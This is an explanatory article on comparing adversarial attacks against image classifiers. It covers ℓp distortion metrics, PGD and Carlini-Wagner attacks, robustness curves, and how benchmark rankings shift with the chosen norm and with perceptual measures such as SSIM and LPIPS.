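# Comparing adversarial attacks: distortion metrics, attack settings and fair benchmarks

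## What is being compared when one attack is said to beat another?

An adversarial attack takes an input that a machine-learning model classifies correctly and searches for a slightly altered version that the model gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013. Researchers have since published many attacks, usually with an experiment in which the new attack does better than earlier ones. They use these attacks mainly to measure robustness, meaning how far an input has to change before the model's answer changes. "Better" may mean that an attack succeeds on more inputs or that it needs smaller changes, and an attack that is better in one way is not always better in the other.

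### A classifier and one altered image

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a class label. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Google's Inception v3 network accepts, is a list of 268,203 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale these values to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A loss function measures how wrong the answer is with a single number. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

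Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. An attacker who can see inside the network instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave what became the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the GoogLeNet network labelled "panda", computed the gradient once, and moved every value by 0.007, up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon". That step was about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

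Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough by starting with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If there are n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack, then the score moves by ε·m·n. With 268,203 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by about 19, although no single value has changed visibly. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

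### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original. To judge whether it is small, we need a rule that turns δ₁, …, δₙ into one number, and nearly all work on attacks uses one of four such rules. For example, changing a three-pixel greyscale image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

- ℓ0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. Here it is 2.
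- ℓ1 is the sum of absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. Here it is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|). Here it is 0.4.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms come from the formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p set to 1 or 2, and ℓ∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same instead of doubling it. Changing the same image by (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) instead gives a perturbation that is larger than the first under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but smaller under ℓ∞.

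Papers follow different conventions for measuring distortion, so comparing their numbers directly can be misleading. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once under ℓ0 however many of its three values have changed, whereas an earlier ℓ0 attack counted each value separately. Some papers keep pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 while others use 0 to 1, so "ε = 8" in one paper is equivalent to "ε = 8/255", or about 0.031, in another.

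### Two problems, and an attack for each

An attacker wants to cause a wrong answer with a small perturbation, but smaller perturbations are less likely to succeed. Attacks differ in whether they fix the wrong answer or the perturbation size in advance.

A fixed-budget attack starts from a perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

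A minimum-norm attack requires the misclassification and makes the perturbation as small as it can:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual baseline for comparison. Under ℓ∞, it works as follows.

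1. Start at the original image, or at a random point no further than ε from it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit, and do the same for values that have left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The panda picture came from a single step of this kind.

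Carlini and Wagner built the classic minimum-norm attack. The attack requires the model to misclassify the image, but this condition either holds or fails, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker picks a wrong class t and proceeds as follows.

1. Define the penalty as the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, or 0 if that difference is negative. The penalty reaches 0 when no other class has a higher logit than t.
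2. Use gradient descent to minimise ‖δ‖₂² plus c times the penalty, where c is a weight.
3. Keep the pixel values legal by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.
4. Repeat for different values of c, homing in by binary search on the smallest one that still yields class t, and keep the closest adversarial example.

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so one can be built by running a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

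### From single images to a score

PGD at a given ε returns a yes or a no for each image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance. Papers have summarised them accordingly. For fixed-budget attacks they report the attack success rate at ε:

ASR(ε) = the number of test inputs with d(x) ≤ ε, divided by the number of test inputs,

where d(x) is the size of the perturbation that the attack found for input x. For minimum-norm attacks they tend to report the median of d(x), the size at which the attack has succeeded on half the inputs. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that runs 102 attack implementations under common conditions, object that nobody can compare a success rate in one paper with a median in another.

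The two summaries can also name different winners on the same data. Suppose that attacks A and B each find adversarial examples for five images, at these distances:

| Attack | Distances found | Median | Success at ε = 0.25 | Success at ε = 0.5 | Success at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

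B has the better median and wins at ε = 0.5, but A wins at 0.25 and 0.8. A paper that printed only one of these columns would show a clear winner, and its readers could not know what the other columns showed.

A robustness curve gives more information than a success rate at one ε or a median distance. It plots robust accuracy, ρ(ε), against the budget ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so ρ(ε) = 1 − ASR(ε). The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, because at ε = 0 the only errors are those the model makes without an attack, and it falls as ε grows. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. The success rate at one ε gives one point on the curve, and the median distance is the ε at which the curve crosses 50%. The distances from a minimum-norm attack give every point at once, while a fixed-budget attack must be run separately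 at several values of ε. Reducing the curve to one number requires further choices, which area-based scores are meant to settle.

The success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. The formula above divides by all test inputs and counts those that the model already gets wrong as successes at distance 0. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) instead computes the success rate only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900, robust accuracy is 45% either way, but the success rate is 55% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

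### Why every result is only an upper bound

No attack of either kind is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. When an attack returns an adversarial example at distance d(x), anyone can run the model to confirm that the true smallest distance is at most d(x). When an attack finds nothing within ε, there may be no adversarial example there, or the search may have failed. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note that the measured robustness curve can only lie on or above the true curve, since each measured distance is at least as large as the true one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise treats robust accuracy under attack as an upper bound, because stronger attacks may not have been discovered yet.

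Researchers can work out how loose the bound is only for small networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a program that can prove whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, and applied it to a network with about 20,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. Where the program finished in time, the Carlini-Wagner attack had come within about 12% of the true minimum on average under ℓ∞, and within about 6% under ℓ1, where enough runs finished only on a version of the network trained to resist attack. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack had found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum.

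Taking the best result from several attacks gives a closer estimate of the true minimum distance. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, found that a pool of seven attacks overestimated this distance by only 2% to 5% on average, again on small networks. They also proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, so an efficient exact method for all such networks is very unlikely. The gap remains unknown for networks of realistic size. Scionis and colleagues, who tested 30 robust models in 2026, still had to use the best result from a pool of attacks in place of the true minimum.

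The error always makes the model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network, trained on the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with successively stronger methods. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under a short run of PGD and 45.8% under a longer one. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. That figure cannot be right as a measure of robustness, because an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, as in the three-pixel example, and a classifier can give that grey image only one label.

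### Comparing attacks and comparing defences

The same bound makes it fairly safe to compare attacks with each other. If two attacks are run on the same model and the same image, the one that returns the smaller valid perturbation has done better, whatever the true minimum is. Likewise, when several attacks are compared on a fixed model, the best is the one with the lowest robustness curve. The comparison cannot show how much that attack could still be improved.

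A comparison of defences instead fixes the attack, varies the models, and ranks the model with the highest curve first. The bound gives no such protection here, because a model's measured curve may be higher either because the model is more robust or because the attack failed on it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested models by Pang and colleagues and by Carmon and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under an improved form of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, Pang's model kept 89.48% robust accuracy and Carmon's kept 61.74%. A variant that used a different loss and targeted chosen wrong classes reduced Carmon's model to 59.54% and Pang's to 0.00%. Ranking the two models by the first attack alone would have put one with no measurable robustness well ahead of one of the best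 then available. Larger test suites have reduced this danger but not removed it. Scionis and colleagues make the same complaint about AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein went on to assemble and that the main public ranking of defences uses. They argue that a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the procedure gives no way to tell which.

A ranking of defences is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the attack behind it is strong, and that evidence has to come from comparing attacks. To compare them, the experimenter has to choose a distortion metric, a value of ε (unless reporting a whole curve), and settings for each attack, which can change its result considerably. The attacks also need equal amounts of computation. Counting steps is not enough to ensure this, because some attacks make two passes through the model per step and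 others restart or tune themselves along the way. The choice of code matters too. Cinà and colleagues found that different libraries' versions of the same attack can give very different results. They also averaged over several target models, because an attack that works well on one model may do poorly on another.

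## Why does the ranking of attacks depend on the distance measure?

Suppose two attacks each make a model misclassify the same image. One changes a single value by 0.5, and the other changes 100 values by 0.02 each.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 values changed by 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The attack that makes one large change has the smaller distortion under ℓ0 and ℓ1, while the attack that makes 100 small changes has the smaller distortion under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Both attacks succeeded, so their ranking depends only on the distance measure.

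Perturbations that are the same size under one distance measure can differ greatly under another. If a perturbation changes k values, its ℓ2 size is between 1 and √k times its ℓ∞ size, and its ℓ1 size is between 1 and k times its ℓ∞ size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ size can differ by a factor of about 55 under ℓ2 and 3,072 under ℓ1.

### Perfect attacks disagree too

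Better attacks would not remove the disagreement. A linear classifier shows why, because its smallest perturbation has an exact formula.

The classifier's total is a weighted sum of the input values, as in the linear model from the previous section, plus a constant. With two classes, a positive total gives one class and a negative total gives the other. Call the total for the original input the margin, m, and take it to be positive. A perturbation δ changes the total by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. It reaches the boundary between the classes when w·δ = −m, and a slightly larger step in the same direction crosses it. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the total:

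|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Because δ has to move the total by m, its size cannot be less than m/‖w‖q. Some perturbation always reaches this limit (ignoring the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1), so

smallest distance under ℓp = m / ‖w‖q.

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights (3, 4), and an example has a margin of 1. The smallest distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the largest weight under ℓ1 (1/4 = 0.25), by the Euclidean length of the weights under ℓ2 (1/5 = 0.2), and by the sum of the weights under ℓ∞ (1/7 ≈ 0.143). The perturbation that achieves the smallest distance is different under each measure.

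| Smallest perturbation under | δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.25) | 1 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 2 | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.143, −0.143) | 2 | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |

Under ℓ1, a unit of change adds the same distance whichever value it is applied to, so the best attack changes only the value with the largest weight. Under ℓ∞, the distance is the size of the largest change, so once one value has moved by 0.143, moving the other by the same amount adds nothing to the distance. Under ℓ2, large changes add disproportionately more distance, and the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight.

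The ℓ2 solution scores 0.16 under ℓ∞, 12% more than the minimum. Someone who saw only the ℓ∞ column would conclude that the ℓ2 attack had stopped too early, although no attack can improve on it under ℓ2. The gap grows with more inputs and uneven weights. With 100 weights of 1, one weight of 10 and a margin of 1, the ℓ2 solution changes one value by 0.05, while the ℓ∞ solution changes every value by about 0.009. A test with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 would count an optimal ℓ2 attack as a failure.

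With more than two classes, the metric can also change which wrong class is nearest. Suppose the weights (3, 4) separate the correct class from wrong class A, the weights (4.5, 0) separate it from wrong class B, and both margins are 1. Class B is 0.222 away under every norm with p ≥ 1, while class A is 0.25 away under ℓ1 and 0.2 away under ℓ2. A perfect untargeted attack would therefore end in class B under ℓ1 and class A under ℓ2.

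Attacks use the same formula as a local approximation for neural networks, which are not linear. DeepFool, an early ℓ2 attack, treats the network as linear around the current point, computes the smallest perturbation that would cross the boundary, takes that step and repeats. In a new minimum-norm version of PGD, Scionis and colleagues use the dual norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary before the search begins. The metric therefore affects each step an attack takes as well as how the experimenter scores the result.

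### The penalty on real networks

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured something close to this penalty on image classifiers. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets an attack put it all on a few values, as ℓ1 attacks tend to do. Shirian and colleagues added a cap on the change to any single value (an ℓ∞ budget) to three of these attacks and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate.

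They tested 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, all with ordinarily trained models. The tightest such cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. At those caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. For example, the ℓ1 version of APGD, Croce and Hein's improved form of PGD, was tested against a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255, which reduced the median largest change by 97%. A comparison under ℓ∞ would have made the uncapped version look very weak, although the same method does nearly as well once the cap is part of its search.

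Shirian and colleagues also clipped every value in finished perturbations to the cap. This gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower than enforcing the cap during the search. Clipping discards part of the change, and the attack cannot compensate by changing other values. An attack may therefore score poorly on a second metric only because its search did not limit that distance.

An experimenter also cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the cap's effect depends on the attack and the model. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD kept 95% of its success under a cap of 8/255, but SLIDE needed a looser cap of 32/255 to do the same. Part of that difference may arise because the capped runs also replaced one of SLIDE's routines. The effect varied more among models trained to resist attack. In one case, against an ImageNet transformer, a cap of 4/255 raised APGD's success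 from 63.5% to 67.3%. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful ones.

### Carlini and Wagner's three attacks

The simplest way to avoid putting an attack at a disadvantage for optimising a different metric is to build a separate attack for each metric and compare it only with attacks that optimise the same one. Carlini and Wagner did this for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their ℓ2 attack is the penalty method from the previous section. It would need changes to work under ℓ0 or ℓ∞, for a different reason in each case.

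The ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient, because slightly adjusting a pixel that has already changed does not affect the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack therefore uses their ℓ2 attack to find pixels that do not matter.

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the ℓ2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the penalty there. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.
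3. Restore the pixel that contributed least, and forbid any further change to it.
4. Run the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the last solution.
5. Stop when the ℓ2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

Removing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it gave ℓ0 distances 1.5 times as large.

The ℓ∞ distance is hard to minimize with gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent reduces only the first. The second may grow past it in the same step, and the next step then reduces only the second. The search can go back and forth like this without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the ℓ∞ term with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, proportional to the excess. The threshold starts at 1, and whenever all changes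 are below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues. This reduces all the large changes together.

Carlini and Wagner compared each of their attacks with others under the same distance measure. For ℓ0, they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones. For ℓ2, they used DeepFool. For ℓ∞, they used the one-step attack from the panda example (fast gradient sign) and a version that takes many smaller steps (iterative gradient sign). They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the mean distance to the easiest wrong class, using the better of the two ℓ∞ comparison attacks in each case. All the attacks in the table succeeded on every image.

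| Metric | Dataset | Carlini-Wagner attack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 17 (JSMA) |
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 20 (JSMA) |
| ℓ2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 (iterative gradient sign) |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 (iterative gradient sign) |

How much Carlini and Wagner's attacks improved on earlier ones depends on the metric. Under ℓ0 and ℓ2, their attacks needed between a fifth and two thirds of the distance that earlier attacks needed. Under ℓ∞, the distances were close, and the earlier attack did better on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner described their attacks as never worse than earlier ones. Their ℓ∞ attack did better on harder tasks. When the target was the least likely class on ImageNet, its mean distance was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for iterative gradient sign.

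A comparison within one metric also needs competing attacks that are feasible to run on the dataset. JSMA searches for the best pair of values to change, which would take about 2³⁶ operations per step on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner counted it as failing on every image there, and their own ℓ0 attack ranked first without a working competitor.

These 2016 experiments support a separate claim for each of the three metrics. They do not test whether the ideas behind a good ℓ2 attack also make a good ℓ∞ attack. Testing that would require building many attacks from the same components and ranking them under several norms.

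### 576 attacks from the same parts

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, did this by splitting known attacks into six choices:

- the loss function (four options, including none at all)
- a rule for turning gradients into a map of which inputs matter most (three options, including no rule)
- the norm that shapes each step (ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞)
- whether to begin from a random point near the input
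- whether to use Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution to keep values legal
- the optimiser, meaning the rule that turns gradients into steps (four options)

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, 192 for each norm. Eight were already known, including PGD, DeepFool and JSMA. The norm determines how each step uses the gradient. An ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, an ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and an ℓ0 step changes only the value with the largest gradient.

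The experiments used seven datasets. Three contained images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The other four contained measurements of websites (to detect phishing), computer memory (to detect malware) and network traffic (two datasets). Every attack was untargeted and ran for 1,000 steps in each of ten trials.

Sheatsley and colleagues also changed what an attack has to pay for. Their budget adds computing time to distance:

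B = ‖δ‖p + θ·T,

where T is the time needed to produce the adversarial example and θ is the weight on time. They varied θ from 0, the usual case in which time is free, to 2. Suppose that one attack finds a perturbation of size 0.12 in 0.10 units of time and another finds one of size 0.24 in 0.02 units. At θ = 0 the costs are 0.12 and 0.24, so the slow attack wins. At θ = 2 they are 0.32 and 0.28, and the fast attack wins.

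The ranking is based on curves that plot the model's accuracy under each attack against the budget B. The lower envelope of these curves shows the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and the envelope, so a smaller area is better. None of the 576 attacks matched the envelope at every budget. The envelope uses one attack for all inputs at a given budget, whereas an attack pool uses the best attack for each input, so the pool's curve is as low or lower.

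Sheatsley and colleagues then compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On MNIST, rankings carried over fairly well when θ changed within a norm, but poorly from one norm to another, and worst between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The penalty described above explains part of this, because each ranking covered all 576 attacks, and two thirds of them took steps designed for a norm other than the one used to score them.

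Other parts of an attack also help under one norm and hurt under another. Starting from a random point helped in 51 of the 83 statistically significant comparisons that tested it, but it badly hurt attacks under ℓ0 because it changes nearly every pixel before the search begins. Among the MNIST attacks with ℓ0 steps that pushed accuracy below 1%, those without a random start needed an ℓ0 budget of between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those with one needed at least 0.60. The tanh substitution most visibly hurt attacks with ℓ∞ steps.

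However, matching the step to the metric did not always help. Sheatsley and colleagues tested 42 hypotheses about whether ℓ∞ or ℓ2 steps work better when perturbation size is measured in ℓ2, and ℓ∞ steps worked better in 21. They suggest that following the exact size of each gradient entry is often unnecessary. The linear example makes this plausible, since its ℓ∞ solution was only 1% longer than the best possible under ℓ2, though it would have been 29% longer with weights as uneven as ten to one. An attack's ℓ∞ or ℓ2 label therefore does not reliably predict which metric it will do well on.

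Even under a fixed norm, the ranking depends on the model and the dataset. The clearest example is adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples. Sheatsley and colleagues took the ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model under ℓ2, ignoring computing time. On an adversarially trained model, the median rank of these attacks was 445th out of 576. Ten attacks drawn at random would have had a median rank of about 288th, so choosing attacks by their results on the ordinary model was worse than choosing at random. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset under any norm. Across the other datasets, rankings were most stable under ℓ0.

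The ranks of well-known attacks in this study need some caution. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 attacks with ℓ2 steps on MNIST by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack came only 69th. But they had fixed its weight c at 1 instead of searching for the best value, because the search would have made its computing time incomparable with that of the other attacks. They also left out the special versions of known attacks for norms other than ℓ2, including Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks. The broad finding about norms is based on hundreds of attacks and does not depend on any single one.

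Newer results are also consistent with this. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues had to build a separate group of strong attacks for each of four norms, and the attacks that received most of the queries differed between groups.

### What a combined ranking would assume

Taking a plain average over the norms to pick one winner makes little sense, because the distances are in different units. An ℓ0 distance of 16 pixels would dominate an ℓ∞ distance of 0.16 in the average. The obvious fix is to divide each distance by the best one achieved under that norm, or to average ranks. The three perturbations from the linear example show what happens under these fixes.

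| Smallest perturbation under | Mean ratio to the best, over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Mean rank, over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Mean ratio to the best, with ℓ0 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.33 | 2.33 | **1.25** |
| ℓ2 | 1.08 | **1.67** | 1.31 |
| ℓ∞ | **1.05** | 2.00 | 1.29 |

Each method of averaging has a different winner, even though every perturbation in the table is an exact optimum. Averaging ratios treats being 10% above the minimum as equally bad under every norm, while averaging ranks ignores the size of the gaps between places. Both also depend on which norms are included, and adding ℓ0 moved the ℓ1 solution from last place to first.

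The usual distance measures are not necessarily the best ones. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) ran attacks for values of p between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.05. They wanted perturbations that were both sparse (most of the change is on few values) and smooth (neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts). The best compromise was between p = 1.3 and p = 1.5, and the best p depended on the model and the dataset.

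Duhme and colleagues needed a way to convert between norms to compare them. For every model, dataset and norm, they chose the ε at which the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, so two budgets count as equal when they reduce accuracy by the same proportion. This suits their purpose, which was to compare the shapes of perturbations, but it cannot help to rank attacks by strength. It makes all the attacks equally successful by construction, since a stronger ℓ1 attack, for example, would receive a smaller ℓ1 budget.

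Any single score therefore weights the norms against each other, whether or not the experimenter states the weights. Sheatsley and colleagues stated the weight θ that they put on computing time and showed how the rankings changed with it. Anyone who combines norms could do the same. If one attack has the lowest robustness curve under every norm, it ranks first under any positive weights, so there is no need to choose them.

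Another option is to build several metrics into the task, as the caps on ℓ1 attacks did. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a perturbation that is small under ℓ2, then sets to zero the changes that are not needed for misclassification. On MNIST, it reports 8.1% less ℓ2 distortion with 47% of the pixels left untouched. Setting two limits at once specifies a particular kind of attacker, for example one who may alter only some of the pixels and none of them by much. The limits still have to be chosen based on the application, and a fair comparison would give every attack the same pair of limits during its search.

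## Do these distances measure what a person would notice?

Papers on image classifiers often justify a small perturbation budget by saying that a person would not notice the change. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) points out that ℓp norms are also used to limit what the attacker can do. Most experiments that test the claim about noticing with human viewers have found evidence against it.

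### Equal size, unequal visibility

Suppose a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels shows a light square (value 0.8), 100 pixels wide, on a dark background (0.2). Shifting the image one pixel to the right turns 100 light pixels dark at the square's left edge and 100 dark pixels light at its right edge. The table compares this shift with two changes to the whole image.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
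|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 200 | 120 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Every value rises by 0.03 | 40,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Every value rises or falls by 0.03 at random | 40,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.03 |

Most people would miss the shift and the faint brightening, but the random changes look like grain on the flat areas. The brightening and the grain are the same size under every ℓp norm, and the shift is 20 times as large as either under ℓ∞.

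Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, show the same effects in photographs. They measure distortion by mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values. A small sideways shift of a portrait has an error of about 870, while obvious noise on the same portrait has an error of only 309. This happens because an ℓp norm uses only the sizes of the changes and ignores where they are, whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, and what the image shows there.

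### How SSIM and LPIPS work

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of two images instead of single pixels. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) computes it as follows.

1. Place a window of 11 by 11 pixels at the same position in both images, giving the centre more weight than the edges.
2. Compute the mean brightness of each patch (μx and μy), its standard deviation (σx and σy), and the covariance of the two patches (σxy).
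3. Combine them:

   SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

4. Repeat for every window position and take the average.

The factors with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical images score 1, so papers often report 1 − SSIM as a distance.

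On a flat grey patch of value 0.5, raising every pixel by 0.03 gives an SSIM of 0.998, while random changes of ±0.03 give an SSIM of about 0.5. If the patch has a strong texture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same random changes give 0.99. This matches human perception, since people notice noise more easily on smooth areas than in texture.

SSIM also scores shifted images poorly, because it compares patches at the same position. Wang and Bovik's shifted portrait has an SSIM of about 0.40, worse than the noisy portrait's 0.58.

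LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares the internal values a neural network computes from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* after finding that the internal values of image classifiers predict human judgements of similarity better than ℓ2 or SSIM do.

1. Run both images through a trained network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer gives a list of numbers for each position in the image.
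2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over positions, then add the results for all layers.

Identical images score 0. The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions, asked which was closer to the original, and collected 484,000 answers. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks. None came from an attack on a classifier, so the metric may not match people's judgements of adversarial examples as well.

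### A large ℓ∞ distance that may look slight

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used MNIST to argue against relying on ℓ∞ alone. Mądry's group had trained a model against PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit and used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which minimises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance. They made adversarial examples on three undefended networks and counted how many transferred, meaning they also fooled the defended model. For PGD, they tried every ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and reported the smallest ε that gave the highest success rate.

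| Attack | Target | Transfer success | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | any wrong class | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
| EAD | any wrong class | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.6 | a chosen class | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| EAD | a chosen class | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

When any wrong class counts as a success, EAD and PGD succeed about equally often, and PGD has the smaller ℓ∞ distance. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's images are still less distorted, because EAD changes a few pixels a lot and leaves most of the picture clean, while PGD adds noise to the whole picture. They found PGD's noise visible even at ε = 0.3, where the attack rarely transferred.

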